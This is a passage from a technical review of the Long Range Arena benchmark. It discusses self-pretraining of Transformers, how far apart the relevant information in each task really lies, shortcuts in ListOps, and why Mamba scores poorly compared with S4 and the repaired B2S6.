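Neither rotary encoding nor the training techniques are enough alone. Replacing rotary encoding with learned positions lowers the score by 16 points, and removing the training techniques lowers it by 21. The size of each effect depends heavily on the task. On Text, both fixed encodings work well and learned positions do badly, while on ListOps only rotary encoding scores above 50%.

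The last row also shows how much from-scratch scores vary between experiments. Its rotary Transformer was trained on labels alone, like the one in the experiments of Amos and colleagues, but it averages 65.0 on these five tasks, while theirs averages 72.2. On Image the difference is 16 points. A single score for "the Transformer from scratch" therefore also depends on the choice of model size and training settings.

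The same techniques also worked for gMLP, which Miralles-González and colleagues used as a long convolution with unrestricted kernels. It averaged 85.98, above S4 and S5. Li and colleagues had shown that kernels with few parameters and decaying weights are enough to score well. The gMLP result indicates that, with richer training, kernels need neither property to score well on these five tasks.

### Why labels alone train attention poorly

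Coser and colleagues looked for the part of the Transformer that benefits from self-pretraining. They first trained models from scratch with all attention weights frozen at their random starting values. Accuracy didn't change on ListOps, Text and Retrieval. It rose from 50.3% to 53.5% on Image and fell from 67.2% to chance on Pathfinder. So on four of the five tasks, a Transformer trained only on labels made almost no use of its ability to learn which tokens to compare.

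They then pretrained a one-layer model on Image and copied only the weights that produce queries and keys, leaving everything else random. After training on the labels, this model reached 60.7% accuracy, about the same as one that kept all its pretrained weights (60.3%). Copying everything except those weights gave 50.2%, close to the 48.6% of a model trained from scratch. In this small model, almost all the benefit of pretraining came from the query and key weights.

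Part of the explanation may be how the model combines its outputs. At the start of training, the attention weights are nearly uniform, so each token's output is roughly the average of all the values. The classifier then averages these outputs again. If a small change makes every token attend more to its neighbours and less to distant tokens, but each token still receives the same total weight, the overall average stays the same. The classification error doesn't change either, so its gradient in that direction is zero. Coser and colleagues proved this for a simplified attention layer. Predicting hidden tokens avoids the problem because the model has to predict each one separately, and neighbouring pixels are good evidence about a missing one.

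The attention patterns fit this account. After self-pretraining, tokens attended mainly to their neighbours. This suits the benchmark, since Miralles-González and colleagues found that short-range models are surprisingly accurate on it. But building in a preference for nearby tokens did not replace pretraining. ALiBi builds in this preference by subtracting a penalty from each attention score in proportion to distance. In a model trained from scratch, ALiBi alone raised the Image score from 50.1% to 56.4% but left Pathfinder at chance.

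The two groups disagree about why self-pretraining helps. Amos and colleagues report that most of their from-scratch models fitted the training data almost perfectly, so they attribute the gain to better generalisation. Coser and colleagues attribute it to easier optimisation, because they found that pretraining also raised training accuracy by a large margin on Image and Pathfinder, even when the pretraining data came from a different task. Both can be right, because they studied models of different sizes. A larger model can memorise its training examples without learning useful attention patterns, while a smaller one may fail even to fit them.

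### Extra computation, the rules and small datasets

Self-pretraining takes more computation. In the replication, 200 epochs (passes through the data) of pretraining came before 100 epochs on the labels, which tripled the training time. To see whether longer training alone would explain the gains, Amos and colleagues fixed the total at 150 epochs for Image and 30 for Text and varied the share spent on pretraining:

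| Share of epochs spent on pretraining | Transformer, Image | Transformer, Text | S4, Image | S4, Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 79.1 | 87.8 | 87.5 |
| 20% | 84.5 | 90.2 | 87.2 | 89.5 |
| 40% | 85.0 | 90.6 | 87.7 | 89.1 |
| 60% | 84.3 | 90.7 | 87.6 | 88.9 |

The Transformer gained 9 points on Image and 11 on Text when a fifth of its epochs were moved to pretraining. The comparison is close to fair because both kinds of epoch take about the same time. In the replication, an epoch on Image took 48 seconds for pretraining and 56 for training on labels. Extra computation therefore can't account for the gains on these two tasks. Coser and colleagues also found that ten epochs of pretraining were enough for a large improvement on Image and ListOps, although Pathfinder needed about 100.

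A second objection, which is correct, is that pretraining breaks the Arena's rules. The new scores should be compared with the 2020 ones only if every model is trained the same way. But self-pretraining uses no extra data, so it avoids the main problem that led Tay and colleagues to exclude pretraining. The methods of Miralles-González and colleagues are harder to defend because they also break the rule against augmentation. Their Pathfinder model was trained on three times as many labelled drawings, though they cut the number of epochs to keep the number of training steps the same.

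The most serious defence of the original rules is that learning from little data is valuable in itself. Some real problems come with few examples and a small computing budget, and S4 reaches 86.09 from labels alone, while the best comparable Transformer reaches 74.28. This is a real advantage in inductive bias, but it is little evidence of whether a Transformer can use distant tokens once it has learned which ones matter. Miralles-González and colleagues recommend standard techniques against overfitting, so that researchers can measure data efficiency separately from long-range ability. Pretraining also matters when datasets are small. When Amos and colleagues cut the training sets for Image and Text to a small fraction of their size, self-pretraining improved S4's accuracy by as much as 30% in relative terms, far more than with the full data.

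### The gap on raw speech

Self-pretraining did not close the gap everywhere. Amos and colleagues also tested both models on Speech Commands, a collection of short recordings in which the model has to recognise one of 35 words from about 16,000 sound samples, and on sequential CIFAR-10 with colour photographs:

| Task | Transformer, from scratch | Transformer, self-pretrained | S4, from scratch | S4, self-pretrained |
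|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, causal | 84.55 | 86.13 | 93.60 | 95.09 |
| Speech, both directions | 86.93 | 91.49 | 96.08 | 96.52 |
| Colour photographs | 79.41 | 90.29 | 91.13 | 91.67 |

On the photographs, the gap between the two architectures shrank from 12 points to about one. On speech, it fell from nine points to five when the models could use both earlier and later samples. Causal models, which can use only earlier samples, remained nine points apart, and the self-pretrained Transformer made almost three times as many errors as S4. The Transformers again attended only within blocks, here 4,000 samples long, and to neighbouring blocks, so full attention might have done better. Model size is less likely to explain the remaining gap, because Amos and colleagues matched the Transformers to S4 in size for this experiment.

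## How far apart the information in the tasks really lies

Better training raised the Transformer's scores on the Long Range Arena, but even a high score is weak evidence of memory if a model can reach it using nearby tokens. Miralles-González and colleagues estimated the dependency length of five tasks by training networks that cannot combine tokens more than a set distance apart and measuring how much this limit lowered accuracy.

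### A network with a short reach

The network is a stack of ordinary convolutions with small kernels. With a kernel of size 5, a layer updates each token using that token and the two on either side. The next layer does the same with the updated tokens, so each token now depends on tokens up to four places away. If each layer covers r tokens on either side, a stack of n layers reaches r × n tokens in each direction.

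On Text, the network has four layers, and a kernel of size 5 reaches 2 bytes each way in each layer, or 8 bytes in total. Each output therefore depends on a window of 17 bytes, which is long enough for a phrase like "waste of time" but too short for most sentences. The network still classified 88.96% of the film reviews correctly, compared with 90.43% for MEGA, the model that combines attention with a moving average.

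| Task | Layers | Guessing | Kernel 5 | Kernel 31 | Kernel 61 | MEGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 4 | 50 | 88.96 | 89.33 | 85.41 | 90.43 |
| Retrieval | 4 | 50 | 90.32 | 89.46 | 89.04 | 91.25 |
| Image | 6 | 10 | 46.63 | 79.84 | 83.62 | 90.44 |
| ListOps | 6 | 10 | 45.24 | 52.93 | 52.73 | 63.14 |
| Pathfinder | 6 | 50 | 51.80 | 51.20 | 72.28 | 96.01 |

Miralles-González and colleagues say that kernels of size 61 come close to the best published results on all the tasks. They express each score as a percentage of MEGA's, which flatters the small networks on tasks with two possible answers. On Pathfinder the figure is 75%, but guessing alone would give 52%. A fairer calculation first subtracts the score for guessing from both models:

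(72.28 − 50) / (96.01 − 50) = 48%

The next table gives the share of MEGA's margin over guessing that each network keeps, calculated from the published scores:

| Task | Kernel 5 | Kernel 31 | Kernel 61 | Published ratio, kernel 61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 96% | 97% | 88% | 94% |
| Retrieval | 98% | 96% | 95% | 98% |
| Image | 46% | 87% | 92% | 92% |
| ListOps | 66% | 81% | 80% | 84% |
| Pathfinder | 4% | 3% | 48% | 75% |

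Models lose almost no performance on the two text tasks, Text and Retrieval, with a window of 17 bytes. On Pathfinder, they lose nearly all their performance at kernel size 31 and about half at size 61. The claim that the Arena is mostly local therefore fits the text tasks far better than Pathfinder.

### Averaging clues and combining them

According to the settings in the paper's appendix, the network averages its outputs over all positions before classifying. Every part of the review therefore contributes to the answer, so the small kernels do not limit the whole model to 17 bytes.

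Suppose 40 windows in a review contain praise and 10 contain complaints. The average leans towards praise, so the classifier answers "positive". It has combined evidence that lies thousands of bytes apart, but only by averaging it, so the order of the windows makes no difference. A recurrent model could do this with very little memory, because it needs only a running total for each kind of clue.

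Pathfinder can't be solved with a total alone, because two drawings can contain almost the same dashes while a path joins the circles in only one of them. Whether a particular dash matters depends on the chain of dashes that connects it to a circle, so the model has to work out how the dashes fit together before it averages.

### What the kernel sizes show for each task

On Text, accuracy peaked at 90.61% with a kernel of size 7, slightly above MEGA, and fell to 85.41% at size 61. A large kernel can copy a small one by setting its outer weights to zero, so the drop comes from what the network learned, not what it could represent. This also helps explain why Li and colleagues found decaying kernels so important on the film reviews, since the decay steers the model away from distant bytes it doesn't need. Some reviews probably need distant context, but too few to change the score much.

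Attention gives a similar result. In *Simple Local Attentions Remain Competitive for Long-Context Tasks*, Xiong, Oğuz and colleagues (2021) retrained several efficient Transformers on ListOps, Text and Retrieval, training small two-layer models until they converged. Attention restricted to a local window averaged 61.6% on the three tasks, 0.1 points below the best other method. Local Attention had come last overall in 2020, but the newer version also had one global token that exchanged information with all the others, which let it collect local clues from the whole input.

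For the Image task, six layers with a kernel of size 5 give each output a window of 25 pixels. A row has 32 pixels, so no output depends on both a pixel and the one directly below it. The network still scored 46.63%, four points above the 2020 Transformer, which had access to every pixel but was trained with a weaker method. At size 61 the window covers 361 pixels, or about 11 of the 32 rows, and accuracy reaches 83.62%. The useful information therefore extends over several rows, but the model can get most of it without connecting opposite ends of the image.

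Pathfinder scores stay between 51% and 53% for all kernel sizes from 5 to 31 and then jump to 72.28% at 61, possibly because a kernel must span 33 positions to include two vertically adjacent pixels. A single layer with a kernel of size 31 can't do this, but several layers together can, so the networks with smaller kernels may have failed partly because they were hard to train. Unlike the networks for the other tasks, the Pathfinder network also divided its features into 32 groups, which restricted how the convolutions could mix them.

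Despite these complications, Pathfinder provides the best evidence among the five tasks that a model combines distant information. A score must be well above 72% to count as such evidence, because the network with a limited window reached that level. gMLP, the long convolution with unrestricted kernels, scored 97.26%, and the 2020 Transformer scored 71.40%. Miralles-González and colleagues did not run Path-X because they lacked the computing resources.

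A newer state space model shows the same split between tasks. *WaveSSM* (Solozabal, Bojkovic and colleagues, 2026) replaces the HiPPO matrix with starting matrices based on wavelets, short waveforms that each describe one stretch of time, so different parts of the state hold different parts of the input. The best of its eight versions beat S4 on ListOps, Text, Retrieval and Image by one to three points. On Pathfinder, two versions scored above 94%, three scored between 62% and 74%, and three learned nothing. All eight failed on Path-X. Solozabal and colleagues suggest that a strong bias towards local structure makes very long dependencies harder to capture. Poor starting weights could also explain some of these failures, as they did when S5 failed on Path-X.

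### Shortcuts in ListOps

A model can get a fair score on ListOps without working out the nested expression, because the outermost operator, which comes first in the sequence, is a strong clue to the answer. If it is MAX, the answer is usually 9, since a single 9 in the outer list is enough to make it 9, and a list of ten random digits contains at least one about 65% of the time. Similarly, MIN tends to give 0 and MEDIAN tends to give 4. Only SUM_MOD gives all ten answers about equally often.

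Miralles-González and colleagues calculated what simple rules would score:

- Always answering 0, or always answering 9, gives about 17%.
- Answering 0, 4 or 9 according to the first operator gives about 36%.

The 2020 ListOps scores fall into the same two groups, with four models near 17% and seven near 36%. ListOps had so much influence on the first ranking of efficient Transformers that the ranking depended heavily on which models had learned to use a single token.

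On ListOps, the network with a kernel of size 61 keeps about 80% of MEGA's margin over a 10% baseline, but about 62% over a 36% baseline. The network's accuracy barely changes when the kernel size increases from 21 to 61, although the window triples from 121 to 361 tokens. Closing the remaining ten-point gap to MEGA may require longer distances, or a better way to handle nesting at any distance.

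Even the models with the best scores have not learned the whole task. Miralles-González and colleagues examined a Transformer that scored about 63% and found that it still guessed when the outermost operator was SUM_MOD. If the four operators are equally common in that position, the model must have been right about 81% of the time on the other three. For those operators, it had learned to rule out the most common answer in some cases and move its prediction up or down. SUM_MOD is the strictest test of whether a model has used the whole list, because it is the only operator whose result always changes when any single value in the list changes. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement from 36% to 63% came from local patterns.

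### Why a model may attend further than it needs to

These results seem to conflict with the high attention spans that Tay and colleagues reported. They measured the average distance over which a trained Transformer attends, and it was also high for Text, where a window of 17 bytes is enough to classify most reviews.

The difference arises partly because the span includes the distance a model covers when it merely averages. The 2020 Transformer classified a review from a special token, which had to attend to bytes thousands of places away to collect clues from the whole review, even if each clue was only one word long. The small convolutional network collects such clues in its final averaging step, which nobody counts as a long-range dependency.

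Repetition has a similar effect. If a reviewer complains in the first paragraph and again in the last, a model may attend to both complaints although either would be enough to classify the review. Attention may also be spread widely because narrowing it would not have lowered the training loss. That would fit Coser and colleagues' finding that freezing attention at its random starting weights did not change accuracy on Text.

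Limiting a model's reach is a more direct test, because it measures what the model loses without the distant tokens. The result still depends on the network and its training. If a network with a short reach does well, most examples can't require combining distant tokens, but if it does badly, the cause may be either the missing tokens or poor training. *MesaNet* (2025) uses a similar method to sort language benchmarks and reports that on one group of them, a wider attention window improves scores marginally or not at all.

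### Adding locality and smoothness to attention

If the tasks are largely local, a Transformer should do better when its attention favours nearby tokens. Zimerman and Wolf (2024) tested this in *Viewing Transformers Through the Lens of Long Convolutions Layers*, a later version of their paper on the long-range abilities of Transformers. They made two changes to ordinary attention and called the result Local and Smooth (LaS) attention.

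The local part multiplies the score between two tokens at distance d by e^(−αd) before the model converts scores into weights. With α = 0.001, a score of 5 at a distance of 1,000 shrinks to about 1.8. The model can still attend to that token, but the token can't stand out as much from the others. Each attention head has its own fixed α, and one head has α = 0, which leaves its scores unchanged at all distances.

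The smooth part then replaces each attention weight with the average over three or five neighbouring positions. A token that attends to a distant token must therefore also attend to the tokens beside it. Neither change adds trainable weights.

Zimerman and Wolf also tested a cheaper version that cuts the input into separate blocks of 128 tokens and computes attention only within each block:

| Model | ListOps | Text | Retrieval | Image | Pathfinder | Average |
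|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2020 | 36.37 | 64.27 | 57.46 | 42.44 | 71.40 | 54.39 |
| LaS, whole input | 53.05 | 79.28 | 85.56 | 70.44 | 81.62 | 73.99 |
| LaS, blocks of 128 | 46.21 | 79.11 | 83.84 | 64.90 | 54.61 | 65.73 |

Cutting the input into blocks lowers accuracy by 0.2 points on Text and by 27 points on Pathfinder, where a block covers only four rows of the image. This agrees with the small-kernel results, although the two experiments used very different models. When Zimerman and Wolf made the blocks even smaller, accuracy fell on all four tasks they tested, including Text, which they took as evidence that the model benefits from long context. This evidence is weak for Text, because smaller blocks also split more words and phrases.

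Part of the 20-point gain over the 2020 Transformer comes from better training, especially on Retrieval, so a comparison within the block version is more informative. On the four tasks other than Pathfinder, the block version averaged 63.2% with only the local change, 66.0% with only the smoothing and 68.5% with both. ALiBi, which also penalises distance, averaged 56.5%. Smoothing alone helped more than locality alone, so a preference for nearby tokens is only part of what plain attention lacked.

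Zimerman and Wolf conclude that plain attention failed because it generalised poorly. The changes make attention less flexible, so they can't have improved accuracy by letting the model represent more solutions. Accuracy also rose steadily with more training data. But Zimerman and Wolf did not report training accuracy for these experiments, so the changes may also have made the models easier to train.

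The changes that raised scores on the Arena lowered them on tasks that are not local. In Select, which requires the model to pick out an element of the sequence, plain attention achieved an R² of 0.971 and LaS attention only 0.783 (1 is perfect). LaS attention also still scores about ten points below the revised S4 on the five tasks. Zimerman and Wolf suggest that their models' one-way processing may partly explain this gap.

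State space models have a similar bias. *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* (2025) proves that, in the models it analyses, a token's influence on later outputs falls exponentially with distance.

### How the layout changes the distance

Part of the distance in the image tasks comes from reading the picture row by row, which separates pixels that touch vertically. A model that received the pixels as a grid could follow a path by moving from neighbour to neighbour.

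Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that the length of a dependency always depends on the task's layout and the model that processes it, as well as the task itself. In ordinary long multiplication, a digit of the answer can depend on digits far away through a chain of carries. Wei instead arranged the products of all pairs of binary digits in a grid and trained a small network, with 321 weights, to update each cell from its immediate neighbours. The network trained on numbers of two to six bits. When applied repeatedly, it made no errors in tests on numbers of up to 4,096 bits.

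The grid already contains the product of every pair of digits, so part of the multiplication is done in advance. Information still has to cross the grid, and the number of updates grows in proportion to the length of the numbers. Wei does not count this step-by-step movement as a long-range dependency. But many short steps still make a benchmark demanding, because one mistake can make the final answer wrong. The same distinction applies to Pathfinder, where changing the order of the pixels changes the dependency length in tokens but not the number of steps along a path.

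### Tests that control the dependency length

Miralles-González and colleagues recommend synthetic tasks for a better benchmark. Of the five tasks, Pathfinder was the hardest to solve with short-range evidence, and its designer can change how far apart the relevant information lies by changing the length of the paths. They find natural language inconvenient because it is hard to write tasks that need distant text but little computing power, and they suggest simplified artificial languages instead. They leave the design of such a benchmark to others.

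*Finite-Time Analysis of Gradient Descent for Shallow Transformers* (2026) includes a task in which each number in a sequence equals 0.9 times the number L places earlier, plus random noise, and the model must predict the next number. L therefore sets the dependency length exactly. The noise has a variance of 0.1, so a perfect predictor has a mean squared error of 0.1, while always predicting zero gives about 0.53 once the sequence's variance has settled. Because the lag is fixed, a model can solve the task by timing alone, as in the old copying problem.

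*Fractional State Space Transition for Long Sequence Modeling* (2026) uses a task that spreads the evidence over all distances. Its sequences consist mostly of a background token, with occasional events worth +1 or −1. The label is the sign of a weighted sum in which an event at distance d has weight d^(−0.1), so an event 131,072 tokens back has about 31% of the weight of an event one token back. Models are trained on sequences of 512 tokens and tested on sequences of up to 128,000. They must use information from very far back but need to do little to combine it. A model that only counted the positive and negative events would often get the sign right.

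Another approach is to control how strongly tokens at each distance depend on one another. The usual measure is mutual information, which is how much knowing one part of a sequence reduces uncertainty about another. *L²M* (2025) compares GPT-2 and Mamba models on artificial sequences whose mutual information follows a pattern close to that of natural language. *Advancing AI Challenges for the United States Department of the Air Force* (2025) proposes a public challenge with such data, so that teams can find where each architecture begins to fail.

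*Learning Length-Extrapolatable Recurrent Models* (Jiang, 2026) separates the demands further. Each example in its test suite begins with M items to remember, followed by N inputs that each require an answer. A third number, D, is how many steps in a row depend on the previous one. In one task, the model stores pairs and must recall them later, so N controls how long the pairs must remain available. In another, the model follows a fixed rule from state to state, so D is the length of the chain. In a hybrid task, each example begins with a new rule that the model applies in several separate chains, so the experimenter can lengthen the storage time without lengthening any chain.

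Jiang also tested whether training needs gradients from distant tokens. At a sequence length of 1,024, he blocked the gradient from crossing boundaries placed every 128 tokens. On the task with stored pairs, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 0.6%, close to guessing. On the task with the fixed rule, the blocked part made up only about 2% of the full gradient, measured along the full gradient's direction. The state after 1,000 steps may depend on inputs throughout the sequence, but the model receives the correct state as a target after every step and can learn the rule from those nearby targets. Pathfinder gives one label for the whole drawing, so a model trained only on labels has no intermediate targets along the path.

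## Why models that are good at language can score badly on the Long Range Arena

On most of the Arena's tasks, a model can score well by pooling local evidence, and on all of them it must learn from a limited set of labelled examples. Predicting text places different demands on a model, so one that does it well can still score badly on the Arena. The best-known example is Mamba, a descendant of S4 that Gu and Dao introduced in 2023. Large language models such as Jamba use Mamba layers, but Mamba's published average on the Arena is almost 20 points below S4's.

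### How Mamba decides what to keep

In S4, the step size Δ and the weights B and C stay the same for every token. Mamba computes all three afresh from the current token. If u_k is the list of features for token k, the step size for feature i is

Δ_k = softplus(w · u_k + b_i), where softplus(z) = ln(1 + e^z)

Here w is a list of trained weights that all features share, and b_i is a trained constant for each feature. The softplus function keeps Δ positive. The input weights become B u_k, and the output weights become C u_k. This mechanism, called selection, lets a model skip a filler word and store a name. Mamba computes its recurrence with a parallel scan, as S5 does.

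The effect is easiest to see in a state of one number. Lim and Yoon restate a result from the original Mamba paper: if A = −1 and B is held at 1, the update becomes

x_k = (1 − g_k) x_(k−1) + g_k u_k

where g_k = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and z = w u_k + b. This follows because e^(−Δ) equals 1/(1 + e^z), which is 1 − g_k. The same number therefore sets how much the model writes and how much it forgets. With w = 1 and b = −8, tokens of different sizes have these effects:

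| Token u | Δ | Old state kept | Weight on the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0003 | 99.97% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 0.018 | 98.2% | 1.8% |
| 8 | 0.69 | 50% | 50% |
| 12 | 4.02 | 1.8% | 98.2% |

Suppose the state starts at 1 and 1,000 tokens of value 0 follow. About 72% of the starting value is left at the end. If one of those tokens is 12 instead of 0, only 1.3% is left, and the large token adds almost 11.8 to the state. With Δ fixed at its value for a zero token, as in S4, 72% would be left in both cases and the large token would add only 0.004.

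Erasing what the model remembers is useful if the large input marks the start of a new topic, but if the input is only a bright pixel, the model needlessly loses the earlier part of the image.

### Mamba's scores

Yu and Erichson examined Mamba's weakness in *Block-Biased Mamba for Long-Range Sequence Processing* (NeurIPS 2025). Their main table compares six state space models, including B2S6, their repaired version of Mamba. In the selective models, the state update depends on the current token.

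| Model | Selective | ListOps | Text | Retrieval | Image | Pathfinder | Path-X | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | No | 59.6 | 86.8 | 90.9 | 88.7 | 94.2 | 96.4 | 86.1 |
| S4D | No | 60.5 | 86.2 | 89.5 | 88.2 | 93.1 | 92.0 | 84.9 |
| S5 | No | 62.2 | 89.3 | 91.4 | 88.0 | 95.3 | 98.6 | 87.5 |
| Mamba | Yes | 38.0 | 83.0 | 72.1 | 69.8 | 69.3 | 67.3 | 66.6 |
| S7 | Yes | 63.8 | 87.2 | 91.8 | 61.1 | 65.6 | 61.5 | 71.8 |
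| B2S6 | Yes | 63.9 | 88.3 | 91.4 | 88.8 | 95.9 | 97.9 | 87.7 |

Mamba trails S4 by only four points on Text but by 19 to 29 points on the other tasks. It scores 38% on ListOps, barely above the 36% a model can get from the first operator alone.

The pattern is clearer with S7, which scores slightly higher than S4 on the three tasks made of text or symbols and 27 to 35 points lower on the three made of pixels. This suggests that selection hurts performance on images in particular. Selection alone does not explain Mamba's low scores on ListOps and Retrieval, because S7 also uses selection and does well on both.

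The B2S6 scores are averages over five runs. The other rows appear to come from earlier publications, so the models probably did not share a training recipe. Yu and Erichson describe B2S6 as the first selective state space model to reach the state of the art on the Arena, though two non-selective models in their longer table have slightly higher averages (87.85 and 88.26).

### Shared weights and effective width

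S4D has separate weights B and C for each feature, while Mamba uses one B and one C for all of them. Yu and Erichson argue that this sharing reduces Mamba's effective width, meaning the number of different things its features can compute.

The proof covers a single layer with Δ held constant. The layer multiplies each number in a sequence by d weights to make d features, then passes its last output through a nonlinear function. With enough features and a large enough state, an S4D layer of this kind can approximate any continuous function of the sequence as closely as desired. But there is a continuous function of three or more tokens that a Mamba layer of this kind can't approximate closely, however many features it has.

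The equations show why. If M_i is the weight that produces feature i, Mamba writes an amount proportional to M_i u_k² for that feature. The states of all the features are then identical apart from the factor M_i. The proof sets the last token to 1, and the output for feature i is M_i s, where

s = κ_1 u_1² + κ_2 u_2² + ... + κ_L u_L²

and the κ values depend only on position. The layer's answer depends only on s, so two sequences with the same s always get the same answer. Extra features allow a more complicated function of s but provide no further information about the sequence. In S4D, each feature computes its own weighted sum.

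The theorem holds Δ constant, which removes much of Mamba's selection, and real models have many layers. Yu and Erichson therefore warn against treating the theorem as proof that Mamba can't solve complex tasks.

They also ran an experiment with Δ free to change. The input was a sum of ten cosine waves whose frequencies were the ten smallest primes, and a one-layer model had to recover the strength of each wave. Adding features greatly reduced S4D's error but hardly changed Mamba's. In a more direct test, they made S4D share B and C across features, and its accuracy on the Image task fell from about 88% to below 80%. Sharing these weights could explain a substantial part of Mamba's 18-point deficit to S4D on that task.

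### A forgetting rule suited to words

The numerical example above illustrates the second theorem, which concerns each token's influence on the last output. Yu and Erichson measured a token's influence by how much that output changes when the token changes slightly, as a share of the total over all tokens. They then multiplied one token by a larger and larger number c.

If the token raises Δ, the share of all earlier tokens falls faster than any power of 1/c, so the model effectively forgets them. If the token lowers Δ, its own share falls this fast instead, and the model ignores it. The theorem assumes that A is diagonal with negative entries and that w is not zero, and it holds for almost all inputs and weights. In S4D, the shares do not depend on the input.

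Yu and Erichson think this behaviour helps with language, because only some words in a sentence carry much of the meaning. But they see little reason for pixels of one colour to matter far more than pixels of another. Most Mamba models normalise their features to keep them from becoming very large, which weakens the effect.

The test of the theorem used sequences in which every token was zero except the first and the last. The last token was random noise, and the model had to report the size of the first. S4D succeeded on every combination of sizes tested. Mamba failed when the first token was small and the noise was large.

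### Unstable training on long sequences

When researchers train Mamba on the Arena, a single training step sometimes reduces an accurate model's performance to chance. Yu and Erichson trace this to the parameters that set Δ. They compared how sensitive the outputs of one-feature Mamba and S4D models are to small changes in these parameters.

Multiplying all inputs by c increases Mamba's gradients more than S4D's, by an extra factor of c² for the gradient with respect to b and c³ for the gradient with respect to w. Normalising the inputs largely solves this. Sequence length is harder to deal with. If Δ shrinks as sequences get longer, so that the model can still remember the beginning, the ratio of Mamba's gradient to S4D's can grow at least as fast as the square root of the length. At the square-root rate, going from Pathfinder's 1,024 tokens to Path-X's 16,384 would multiply the ratio by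 four.

The difference arises because S4D's gradient is a sum of terms that can be positive or negative, and many of them cancel out. Mamba multiplies each input by itself, so its gradient contains squares, which are never negative. This part of the proof assumes that the inputs are not too strongly correlated and that S4D's average output is zero. It also sets w to zero, so it describes a model in which Δ does not yet depend on the token.

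In a small training experiment, S4D and Mamba had to learn a fixed weighted sum of their inputs. S4D's error fell smoothly, while Mamba's repeatedly fell and rose again. Freezing the parameters w and b made Mamba's training much steadier.

### B2S6, the repaired model

B2S6 changes Mamba in four ways:

- It divides the features into blocks, each with its own selection weights, an idea that Mamba-2 had already suggested.
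- It adds a trained constant to the input weights of each feature, so that part of what the model writes no longer depends on selection.
- It uses complex numbers in the state, which allow its components to oscillate.
- On the Arena, it trains the parameters that set Δ at a lower learning rate.

Yu and Erichson proved that a single layer with either the blocks or the added constants can approximate any continuous function, again with Δ held constant. Blocks also reduce forgetting. If a large token raises Δ in one block and lowers it in another, the share of earlier tokens falls only as 1/c². With eight blocks and random starting weights, the chance that Δ moves in the same direction in all of them is 1 in 128.

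They tested three of the four changes on the Image task, using a smaller model with 128 features:

| Blocks | Full B2S6 | Without the added constants | Without complex numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.6 | 71.8 | 47.8 |
| 8 | 87.2 | 81.5 | 53.8 |
| 128 | 85.3 | 84.8 | 56.5 |

Removing the complex numbers lowers the score by about 30 points, far more than either of the other changes does, yet none of the three theorems is about complex numbers. The result fits the earlier finding that S4D's accuracy depends on its starting oscillations. Mamba, as Yu and Erichson define it, has a real-valued state, so the lack of oscillation may be a fourth reason for its low scores on images.

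### Comparisons from 2026

Lim and Yoon trained several models with the same recipe on the five tasks other than Path-X. Their own model, Naju, keeps Mamba's token-dependent input and output weights but replaces the step size with two separate gates, one for retention and one for writing, so it can store a new value without forgetting the old ones. This is impossible in the one-number example above.

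Naju, Mamba, Mamba-2 and xLSTM (a modern version of the LSTM) all had six layers and processed the sequence in both directions. Lim and Yoon trained them all with the same learning rate throughout, for 30 epochs on Retrieval and 50 on the other tasks. Naju had the highest average score of the models that completed all five tasks, ahead of Mamba and Mamba-2.

Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Phase and Retention Control for Efficient Adaptive Spectral Recurrence*, included the newer Mamba-3, which can also rotate its state by an amount that depends on the token. They compared it with their own model, SPARC, with the much older GRU and with four other recurrent models:

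| Model | Update depends on token | Image | ListOps | Text | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTU | No | 62.6 | 37.2 | 82.8 | 66.9 |
| LRU | No | 61.7 | 38.6 | 82.2 | 66.2 |
| RG-LRU | Yes | 56.9 | 39.1 | 77.0 | 65.6 |
| GateLoop | Yes | 56.8 | 39.0 | 78.4 | 63.5 |
| Mamba-3 | Yes | 31.7 | 38.0 | 62.9 | 57.0 |
| GRU | Yes | 66.3 | 45.3 | 87.2 | 65.6 |
| SPARC | Yes | 68.3 | 39.4 | 83.2 | 66.9 |

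The GRU beats Mamba-3 on all four tasks, by 35 points on Image and 24 on Text. It also has the best scores on ListOps and Text. A model can score 36% on ListOps using only the first operator, and every model except the GRU is within four points of that, so their order on that task means little.

### How much of the gap comes from training

The three studies used very different amounts of training:

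| | Yu and Erichson (B2S6) | Lim and Yoon | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 6 or 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Features per token | 128 to 512 | 128 | 64 |
| Training on Image | 500 epochs | 50 epochs | 20,000 steps |
| Training on Retrieval | 200 epochs | 30 epochs | 5,000 steps |

If Wang and colleagues used batches of 32 examples, as in their other classification experiments, 20,000 steps on Image amount to about 13 epochs. They trained for 5,000 steps on Retrieval, as did the 2020 comparison, whose scores on that task turned out to be far too low. The LRU scored 60.2% on ListOps when Orvieto and colleagues trained it, but 38.6% when Wang and colleagues did. Wang and colleagues' scores therefore show how quickly small models learn, but are weak evidence of the accuracy those models can eventually reach.

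Mamba-3's Image score looks especially unreliable. In the same study, Wang and colleagues tested the models on greyscale sequential CIFAR-10, which is nearly the same task, with the same number of training steps. Mamba-3 scored 47.2% there, 15 points higher than on the Arena version, while the GRU and SPARC scored four to five points lower. Mamba-3 also beat the GRU at recognising hand gestures from sequences of 945 measurements, 96.6% to 91.7%.

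Short training does not fully explain the low scores, because models with the same training budget also differed. On permuted MNIST, the two models with fixed updates scored about 96%, while RG-LRU, GateLoop and Mamba-3 scored between 64% and 87%. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower scores to token-dependent changes that build up in the components with the longest memory. SPARC limits how far a token can rotate those components, and removing this limit lowered its accuracy on the grey photographs from 63.1% to 50.8%.

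However, selection does not necessarily lower accuracy. When Wang and colleagues let the token change only how fast SPARC's stored state decayed, accuracy was 61.5%, about the same as the 61.0% for a version whose stored state evolved the same way at every step.

### Comparing the same models on language

The GRU's win over Mamba-3 does not show that Arena skill and language skill differ, because Wang and colleagues did not test either model on language. A better comparison comes from Yu and Erichson, who trained three language models of about 250 million weights on a sample of the SlimPajama text collection. All three used Mamba's overall architecture and differed mainly in the recurrent unit:

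| Recurrent unit | Arena average | Perplexity on text (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| S4D | 84.9 | 25.7 |
| Mamba | 66.6 | 21.1 |
| B2S6 | 87.7 | 21.0 |

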